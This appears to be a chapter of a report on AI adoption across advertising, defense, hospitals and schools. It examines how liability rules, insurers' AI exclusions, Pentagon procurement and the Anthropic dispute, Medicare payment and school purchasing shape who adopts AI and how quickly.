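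Meta projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025. His story later won a Pulitzer Prize and appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Its automated systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95 percent certainty of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, which it said was meant to discourage them.

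Immunity could raise the chance of fraud at which a platform finds it worthwhile to block an ad. Suppose an ad earns the platform $1 and, if it is fraudulent, costs its victims $5. If the platform had to repay the victims, it would lose money on average by running the ad once the chance of fraud exceeded 20 percent. If it doesn't have to repay them, blocking the ad loses it $1 and saves it nothing, apart from any effect on fines, users and other advertisers.

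Meta expected fines that were small compared with its revenue from scam ads. One document put penalties at up to $1 billion, while another put revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Meta's spokesman called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. He also denied that the company acts only when regulators force it to. Meta does remove many scam ads. In late 2024 its enforcement team cut the share of its Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19 to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, which it said had always been temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent.

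The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters reporting. A case brought by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose image appeared in scam ads on Facebook, could matter more for automated advertising. He argues that Meta's own tools helped create the ads, and in 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his case under Section 230. If courts accept his argument, Meta's exposure will grow as its AI does more to create ads. In the European Union, under a deal negotiators reached in November 2025, platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after learning of it will have to compensate banks that refund the victims.

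### Defense: immunity for the state and its suppliers

The US government cannot be sued without its consent, a principle called sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to suits over wartime combat or injuries in foreign countries. Service members generally cannot sue it over injuries connected with their service.

Contractors have some protection too. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water. His father sued the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

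- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions are easier to meet for a hatch than for a machine-learning model. A contract for target-recognition software may specify how accurate the model must be but not how it should recognize a target, and a court could decide that this is not precise enough. A supplier that sells the military an ordinary commercial model would also struggle to show that the government chose its design.

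A case about an older automated system suggests that victims would still have little chance in court. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the Aegis air-defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, and a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims under the combat exception. The United States later paid $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting liability.

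The armed forces have not adopted AI quickly despite this protection, so their main obstacles must be something other than fear of lawsuits.

### Education: no claim for bad teaching

Parents have almost no legal remedy if an AI tutor teaches their child a wrong method for a year. In 1976 a California court rejected a claim by a high school graduate who could read only at a fifth-grade level, partly because there is no agreed standard of good teaching and a student can fail for many reasons. Courts in other states have followed it. Schools can still face claims over privacy, discrimination or unfair discipline, including a false accusation of cheating with AI. But qL is close to zero for teaching itself, so liability explains little of why schools have been slow to adopt AI.

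### Whether liability deters innovation

Liability may discourage some new technology, as businesses often argue, but it may also encourage technology that makes care safer. Doctors who fear lawsuits may avoid a risky new tool, but they may also buy tools that prevent injuries. In a series of studies of medical devices, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have examined which effect is stronger.

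Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016) that state caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced medical-instrument patents by about 14 percent between 1985 and 2005. If liability mainly deterred innovation, the caps should have increased patenting. The decline in patents was much larger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, than in dentistry and optics. The caps apparently gave doctors less reason to pay for devices that reduced their risk of being sued. The caps had no significant effect on the most or least valuable patents.

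Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied it with a polymer. Material suppliers earned little from implants, so many stopped selling to implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that implant patents then fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other devices, even excluding the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

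In the adoption rule, these suppliers captured a tiny benefit and faced a very large L. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could face the same problem. A company that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of industries might refuse to serve hospitals if patients' claims could cost it more than it earned from those hospitals.

Lawsuits against the manufacturers did less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which usually lasted about seven years, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new device in that category. The decline among competitors in the category was about half as large. Applications recovered after the case ended, and the defendants' applications for other products did not decline. Companies also filed more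 safety-related patents during the lawsuits. Reports of death and injury suggest that their later devices were safer, but Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device.

These studies contradict the claim that liability deters innovation in general. It delays products in the category under dispute, and it can do serious damage when it falls on a supplier that neither designs the product nor earns much from it. Otherwise it seems to steer companies toward safer products. Most of this evidence comes from one industry and concerns invention more than adoption, and none of it is about AI. It suggests that liability is likely to encourage hospitals to adopt tools that prevent errors, if the tools work, and discourage them from adopting tools whose main benefit is convenience.

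In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that makers of devices with the FDA's premarket approval are immune from many claims under state law. The ruling does not cover devices on the 510(k) route, which nearly all authorized AI devices have used, so makers of those devices can still be sued over design.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a yearly premium. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many losses from AI because nothing in them excluded it, which is known as "silent AI". Adopters often paid nothing extra for this coverage.

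*Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* (The Decoder) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and certain advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and it applies to almost any use of AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

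Insurers worry that a single error could lead to thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. If the hospitals' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year. The yearly average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

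*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 state filings of such exclusions were in force by July 31, 2026, a count from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

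CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that, for many American businesses, an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. Adoption figures do not show this yet, since the share of US firms using AI kept rising between May and October 2026, while the exclusions were spreading. But many firms may not know they have lost coverage until an insurer rejects a claim.

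The exclusions should matter less to doctors than to other small businesses, because separate malpractice insurance usually covers patients' claims. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said in October 2025 that it had no AI exclusion (Medical Economics, 2025). Some British insurers are adding explicit coverage for AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The exclusions affect small adopters most, because a company as large as Meta can cover most of its own losses.

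### Where liability follows harm

| Error | Who usually bears the loss | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tumor | Doctor, hospital or insurer if the patient wins a claim; otherwise the patient | Favors tools that prevent errors, and adds caution |
| Stolen card the bank fails to catch | Bank or merchant | Speeds up fraud detection |
| Unfair refusal of a loan | Lender if someone proves a violation; otherwise the applicant | Slows models that nobody can explain |
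| Scam ad | Victim, or in Britain often the victim's bank | Little restraint on the platform |
| Attack on the wrong target | Victims, unless the government chooses to pay | Little restraint |
| Bad lesson from an AI tutor | Student | Little restraint |

Liability follows harm most closely in card fraud, because customers can see false charges and the law automatically assigns the loss. In medicine, the link is much weaker than doctors' fear of lawsuits suggests. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence made a malpractice claim.

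Among the fast adopters, advertising platforms have the clearest legal protection. Immunity cannot be the main reason they adopt quickly, since armed forces and schools also have strong protection and adopt slowly, but it does affect what platforms do with AI. A British bank that lets a scam payment through has to refund the customer, while the platform that showed the scam ad keeps its fee, even though both can use AI to detect the scam.

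## Who buys and who pays: defense and hospitals

Lawsuits over AI pose little threat to the US armed forces, yet for years they bought it slowly, largely because of their purchasing process. American hospitals can buy software faster, but when a tool catches a disease early, most of the benefit goes to the patient and the insurer. In the adoption rule, military purchasing mainly lengthens D, the delay before use, while the way hospitals are paid mainly lowers s, the captured share.

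### Why the Pentagon was a slow buyer

The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) starts planning each year's budget about two years ahead. Congress then approves money for particular programs and purposes, such as research or equipment. An officer who found useful software in the spring of 2026 might have no money for it until October 2027, unless someone moved money from another project. AI companies replace their models several times in that period.

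Software also needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. Staff describe how the system protects data, testers look for weaknesses, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining security risk. This can take many months, and a second command may repeat the review for the same product. Unclassified, secret and top-secret work run on separate networks, so one product may need several authorizations.

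Even a successful trial often did not lead to adoption. A research office can pay for a prototype, but lasting use generally requires a program of record, which has its own place in the budget. Contractors call the gap between the two the "valley of death", because a small company can run out of money while it waits. Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that detects objects in drone video, took about six years to become a program of record.

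The Pentagon also had no reliable way to learn from one purchase to the next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. It recommended that all four start collecting lessons from their purchases systematically.

These rules exist for good reasons. Congress controls the military partly through its budget, and security reviews help keep spies out. But the rules can delay a harmless drafting tool for as long as they delay a weapon.

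### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first." His strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) targets most of the older obstacles.

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange with vendors to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company with an excellent model could lose a contract if it delivers updates slowly.

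In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI platform early the next month. It arrived about two months later than that, on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). This was OpenAI's first product on the platform, so it doesn't directly test the 30-day goal, but security reviews evidently still take time.

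A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can now waive any requirement not set by statute. If Navy rules require a second security review of software the Army has already authorized, the board can waive that review. It cannot waive a law on competitive bidding or spend money Congress has not approved. To bypass the budget cycle, Hegseth relied on money from a 2025 spending law and a reserve inside the department.

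The memorandum lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the possible "blockers". Removing any test reduces C and D in the adoption rule, but removing a useful one also raises q, the chance of a costly error, and the increase may go unnoticed until an error happens.

The data orders gave each part of the department 30 days to deliver a catalog of its data and explain how to get access. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. These rules should make existing data easier to get, but they cannot supply missing labels.

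Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Under these terms, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

The reasoning behind these orders is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that the AI does not quite do what its users intend. This is easy to accept for office work, where a person can correct a bad draft, but much more doubtful for choosing targets. A targeting error may be irreversible, and much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

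### GenAI.mil and battlefield use

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, shortly before the strategy. The department had 80,000 AI users that month, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using the platform, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. In late September, Graham (2026) reported the highest count so far, more than 2 million users in one week.

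The growth is clearly large, but the figures are inconsistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes another official, James Mazol, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had ever used the platform. That same week, Graham reported 2 million users in seven days. The officials must have been counting different things, or one of them had an old figure. Mazol also dated the 80,000 to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, not December. If he is right, the growth took 20 months instead of nine.

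Mazol estimated that about half a million people, or one in six of the department's personnel, used generative AI "pretty much every day". In late 2025, 12 percent of American workers reported daily use. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes all 1.5 million users in June as daily users, which is three times Mazol's estimate.

Most of this use seems to be office work. Michael has said AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. He did not say whether the reports were as good. Staff shortages also encourage the use of AI. At a conference in April, another official said the department had lost "some really, really good people" to a resignation program and still faced pressure to cut, DefenseScoop reported.

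User counts do not show whether work has improved, and some use is compulsory. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official describes refusing to see staff who had not run their work through AI at least once. Another says a task that takes 20 minutes with a commercial model at home would take four hours on government systems. The same official complains of being unable to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Yet the Department of War reports that its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in six months. Access may differ between offices, or many of these agents may be very simple.

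The strategy gives officials a reason to drive up usage counts. Hegseth ordered that future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage is far easier to measure, so managers who want to keep their budgets may concentrate on getting people to log in.

The military uses systems other than GenAI.mil for battlefield AI. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, Harper reported. That is about a seventeenth of the number who have used GenAI.mil. Maven's software identifies objects in images and video, and commanders use the system to find possible targets. The number of users is an even worse guide to Maven's value than to GenAI.mil's, because a thousand extra users would not make up for misidentifying one hospital. The department publishes no regular figures on how often the system is wrong in combat.

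### The GAO report on responsible AI

The Pentagon's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy predates the current push. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020 and drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), the program was also supposed to speed adoption, because officers would hesitate less to use systems they trusted.

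The program has fallen behind. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of its ten authorized posts were filled in February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, Air Force officials setting up their own oversight had trouble learning what other services were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganization.

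GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said none of the requirements for the system matched the department's responsible AI tenets. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent the 378 the department had reported by February. Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, so some checking may happen outside the understaffed central office.

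GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while most of these posts were empty, so people evidently did not need the program's reassurance before using AI to draft memos. They may need it more for target recognition, where a commander has to decide whether to believe the software. Some checks are also hard for the military to do alone. Air Force respondents said they could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

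### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" terms led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three days, and it refused.

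President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. The department feared that a company able to change its model could disable it during an operation. It cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic said the episode came from a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

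Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations, calling the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority ruled that Anthropic's ability to restrict how Claude works was a risk under a broad 2018 law, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not open enforcement of contract terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to agree or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the court had not decided on by November 20, according to Morse's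 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

The department replaced Claude fairly quickly. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and had switched Maven months earlier. An order in March had allowed at most 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, so the remaining 10 percent was about a week overdue. Michael also said relying on a single model had been a mistake. A customer this large can switch suppliers in half a year, so it is hard for any one company to control how the military uses AI.

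The remaining limits come from law and the department's own policies. Defenders of the "any lawful use" terms argue that elected governments, not companies, should set such limits. Critics reply that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, especially in surveillance. Either way, the department has removed one obstacle to uses that could endanger people outside it.

### Military purchasing in China

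China's armed forces also buy AI from companies outside the traditional arms industry. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters had no reported state ownership, and many of these were young. State-owned defense groups and research institutes still won many contracts.

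Such notices leave out secret purchases and do not show whether soldiers use what their commanders buy. Bresnick's earlier study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), found that Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that officers cannot trust. Faster purchasing would not solve those problems in either country.

### How Medicare pays for medical AI

American hospitals get most of their money from insurers. The largest is Medicare, the federal program for people over 65 and some disabled people. For most inpatient stays, Medicare pays a fixed sum that depends mainly on the diagnosis, so a tool that shortens a stay saves the hospital money. If a tool prevents a later stay, Medicare saves money, but the hospital may lose the payment for that stay.

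Suppose software costing $100,000 a year prevents 40 admissions. Medicare would have paid $15,000 for each, and the hospital would have spent $11,000 on the patient's care. Medicare saves $600,000, while the hospital loses $160,000 in earnings and also pays for the software, so its captured share is negative. Medicare reduces this problem by paying hospitals up to 3 percent less if they have too many readmissions for certain conditions.

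In outpatient care, by contrast, doctors and clinics bill for each service with a five-digit code from a list that the American Medical Association maintains. A new technology may first get a temporary code, which lets insurers track it but doesn't oblige them to pay. A permanent code makes payment more likely, but each insurer still decides what to cover and how much to pay.

A few AI tools have received separate payments:

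| Tool | Type of payment | Approximate amount from Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds blocked brain arteries and alerts a stroke specialist | Temporary addition to the fixed inpatient sum, from 2020 | Up to $1,040 per patient |
| Analysis of blood flow to the heart from a CT scan | Outpatient code | $1,000 per analysis |
| Automated screening for diabetic eye disease | Outpatient code, from 2021 | $45 per screening |

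A clinic that screens 500 people a year for eye disease would receive about $22,500 if every insurer paid the same rate of about $45 per person. That money has to pay for a camera, the software and someone to take the pictures. The much larger benefit goes to the few patients whose sight the screening saves, and it does not appear in the clinic's accounts.

Separate payments can also encourage overuse, because a clinic that earns $1,000 each time it runs an AI program has a reason to run it on people who do not need it. In July 2026, Medicare began testing another approach, called ACCESS, in which companies that use technology to manage chronic diseases earn their full payment only if enough patients improve. The FDA's TEMPO pilot admits devices for use in ACCESS.

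### What insurance claims show about use

Insurance claims can show how often doctors use a tool, because each billing code leaves a record. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues searched more than 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023). Of the 16 AI procedures they found with billing codes, only the heart analysis (67,306 claims) and the eye screening (15,097) had more than 10,000 claims. Use was higher in cities, in richer areas and near academic medical centers.

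More than 500 AI devices already had FDA authorization by then, so most of them either had no billing code or hardly ever appeared in the claims. The search missed software that hospitals paid for themselves, including much of what radiologists use, so it underestimates total use. But it is a good measure of the uses that insurers paid for separately, and these were rare. The eye screening had existed since 2018, and tens of millions of Americans had diabetes, most of whom were supposed to have regular eye exams.

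### Why note-taking tools spread faster

Note-taking tools have no billing code of their own either, yet by June 2025 they had reached most hospitals that use Epic's records software. Hospitals pay for them out of their own budgets, so the lack of a separate payment cannot fully explain why diagnostic tools spread slowly. Who benefits matters more. The time that note-taking tools save goes to the doctor and the employer, even if no insurer pays for the software.

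The time savings are smaller than sellers advertise. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Doctors assigned Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on each note than the comparison group, while those assigned Microsoft's DAX saved no statistically significant amount of time. Doctors in both scribe groups used the software in only about a third of their visits, which reduced the average effect.

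In a second trial, Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin gave 66 doctors and other practitioners access to a tool at different times over 24 weeks. The tool reduced participants' combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from work, and they spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. They knew when they had the tool, so enthusiasm may have affected their answers about exhaustion, though not the time the software recorded.

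Some hospitals may value the second effect more than the first. Suppose replacing a doctor who quits costs $500,000, and a note-taking tool prevents one resignation a year among 200 doctors. The tool is then worth $2,500 a year per doctor, even if it saves no time. Neither trial was large or long enough to test whether doctors stay in their jobs longer.

The tools can also bring in money. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), by A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues, studied doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, and measured their output in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set doctors' pay according to the work and cost of each service. Adopting a tool was associated with 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and with 0.8 more visits a week. A routine follow-up visit counts for roughly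 1.3 to 1.9 units of a doctor's work, so the extra visits could account for more than half of the gain. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims. But the doctors chose whether to adopt, so those who wanted to see more patients may have been more likely to do so.

The rest of such a gain may come from billing more for the same visit. Medicare pays about $35 more for an office visit of moderate complexity than for a simple one. A detailed note can justify the higher code by recording a problem that the doctor discussed but would not otherwise have written down. Billing one visit a day at the higher code would add about $7,700 a year. In a policy brief on what they call a "coding arms race", Tinglong Dai, Joseph Kvedar and Daniel Polsky (2025) cite Riverside Health, a health system that reported that its doctors' relative value units rose 11 percent and that it recorded 14 percent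 more of the diagnoses that raise insurers' payments.

Part of this increase may correct earlier underbilling. But if the patient gets the same care, the extra money comes from the insurer, and eventually from people who pay premiums and taxes. In the adoption rule, this money raises the hospital's private return without adding to society's benefit, so a tool could spread faster than that benefit justifies.

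Two pieces of evidence suggest that billing is not the main reason for adopting note-taking tools. First, for-profit hospitals should be the most eager for extra revenue, but they adopted the tools at less than half the rate of nonprofit ones. Second, Kaiser Permanente's doctors were among the earliest large users, even though Kaiser is largely its own insurer and gains little from a higher code for an office visit. Over 63 weeks in 2023 and 2024, more than 7,000 Kaiser doctors used a tool in about 2.5 million visits and saved an estimated 15,791 hours. That is only about 22 seconds per visit, so Kaiser must have valued something else too, perhaps its doctors' satisfaction. Kaiser does have some billing motive, because Medicare pays private plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses.

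Weak evidence for diagnostic tools is also only part of the explanation, since at least one has done better in trials than any note-taking tool. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women had either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or screening with AI. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. In early 2026, the researchers reported that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI, and were 12 percent rarer in their sample.

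A Swedish health service that adopts the software keeps much of this benefit, because it pays the radiologists and will treat the cancers. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each image, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and insurers generally pay no more for a reading with AI. RadNet, a chain of American imaging centers, therefore offered women an AI analysis of their mammograms for $40, and about a third of them bought it.

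## People who adopt before their institutions do: education

AI can also spread without the steps that slow down hospitals and armed forces. A student who opens a free chatbot on a phone needs no budget, contract or security review. In the adoption rule, C and D are close to zero, and s is high because the student keeps the time saved and any improvement in the grade. The main drawback may be that the student learns less, and the student might not notice this until an exam months later.

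### How many students and teachers use AI

Almost all British undergraduates now use AI, but their universities have been slower to provide AI tools. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates taken in December 2025. It found that 95 percent used AI in some way, up from 66 percent in the 2024 edition, and 94 percent had used it for assessed work. Most used it to explain concepts, but 12 percent had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3 percent. The share of students whose university provided AI tools rose from 9 percent in the 2024 edition to 23 percent in 2025 and 38 percent in 2026.

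In spring 2026, 70 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Surveys by the research organization RAND found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December (eSchool News, 2026). *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites a figure of four in five from Stanford University's AI Index. These surveys cover different age groups and ask different questions, so only the two RAND figures show growth.

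The figures for teachers vary even more:

- In spring 2025, 53 percent of English, math and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching, RAND found (Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025)).
- In the same school year, 85 percent of teachers used AI, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology survey described in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).
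- The pollster Gallup's latest figure is 59 percent of school educators, as reported by Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*.

RAND asked only about instruction, which probably explains much of the gap between its figure and the 85 percent. In Gallup's survey, 64 percent of users said AI had freed up time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them.

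### Rules and training

Few American teachers have formal guidance on using AI. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18 percent had formal guidance on at least one of ten work tasks, 48 percent had only informal guidance, and 34 percent had none. For grading and feedback, 58 percent had no guidance of any kind.

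Yet nearly three-quarters of students in another Gallup survey said their school had rules about using AI for schoolwork, up from 51 percent a year earlier, Education Week (2026) reports. Both findings can be right, because a rule against handing in AI-written essays does not cover whether teachers may use AI to grade them. In the Common Sense Media survey, 35 percent of students did not know or understand their school's rules, while 33 percent said they were allowed to use AI and understood the rules. Another 23 percent said their school banned AI, and 9 percent said it seemed to have no rules.

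Training is also patchy. Four in ten teachers have had none (Rubin, *Survey*, November 2026). RAND found earlier that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts (Education Week, 2025). Families may widen this gap, because higher-income parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to do the same (Diliberti, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, 2026). Even free tools such as ChatGPT can spread unequally. Among British undergraduates, 59 percent of those from better-off households used AI to generate text, compared with 51 percent of the rest.

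A school policy seems to make only a modest difference to whether teachers use AI. In a 2025 Gallup study for the Walton Family Foundation, 70 percent of teachers in schools with an AI policy had used AI in the past year, as had 60 percent in schools without one. Teachers in schools with a policy also saved more time, an average of 2.3 hours a week compared with 1.7. Schools that write policies may have keener staff or more money, so the policy may have contributed less than these gaps suggest.

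### What a school must do to adopt AI

Suppose a math teacher asks her school district in October for a tutoring program that gives hints instead of answers. The district might request money for it in January, invite bids in March, settle the privacy terms in May and hold a board vote in June. Students could then start using the program in September, 11 months after she asked, although they could have started using a general chatbot the same evening she made the request.

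Privacy law creates some of the work a school district must do before adopting an AI product. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, an American school can generally share student records with a software supplier without asking parents only if the school controls how the supplier uses them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. A school can consent on the parents' behalf, but only for educational purposes. Many states also require specific terms in suppliers' contracts. A district has to check each product against these rules, but the checks do not apply when a 15-year-old pastes an essay into a chatbot at home.

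State law usually requires competitive bids for purchases above a certain price. The product also has to fit the curriculum. A tutor that teaches fractions a year too early, or by a different method from the textbook, can confuse students and create work for teachers. A general chatbot can cause the same problems, but students can start using it before anyone resolves them.

Finally, the district may want evidence that students learn more with the product. Federal law ranks evidence for school programs in four tiers, with well-run randomized trials at the top, and restricts some grants to programs with stronger evidence. But trials are slow and companies change their products quickly, so a tool may look different by the time researchers publish their findings, as Barnard, Fesler and Loeb point out in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. Neither lawsuits nor results would quickly expose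 a poor choice, because schools face almost no liability for bad teaching and it takes time to see how much students have learned.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, formally purchased a chatbot and still ended up without a working product. In 2023 it hired AllHere, a small education technology company, under a five-year contract worth up to $6 million. AllHere was to build Ed, a chatbot that would use students' grades, attendance and other records to recommend lessons and answer parents' questions. The district launched Ed on March 20, 2024 (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

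Within three months AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had paid about $3 million for a few months of use, under a contract that should have cost at most $1.2 million a year. In the adoption rule, T, the time over which the district could spread its costs, had fallen from five years to about a quarter of a year.

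Ed's connection to student records was its main advantage over a general chatbot, but it also created a privacy risk. A former senior engineer at AllHere told the education news site The 74 that the company had shared students' personal information with outside firms that did not need it, against the district's rules. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and inventing customers.

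The tender therefore added delay without protecting the district from an unreliable supplier. Ed failed because of the company's finances, so its failure is weak evidence about whether such a chatbot could help students. But it shows a risk of specialized products, which often come from small companies. A district that has connected its records to one supplier's product has to start again if that supplier fails, whereas students could switch to another chatbot the same day if OpenAI or Google withdrew a free one.

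### Bans on school devices

Los Angeles and New York, the two largest school districts, both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but became more welcoming within a year. Both became stricter again in September 2026 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles barred its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year, a decision that surprised even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). New York, which had paused software purchases over the summer, banned AI tools for students through eighth grade and allowed only approved ones in high school.

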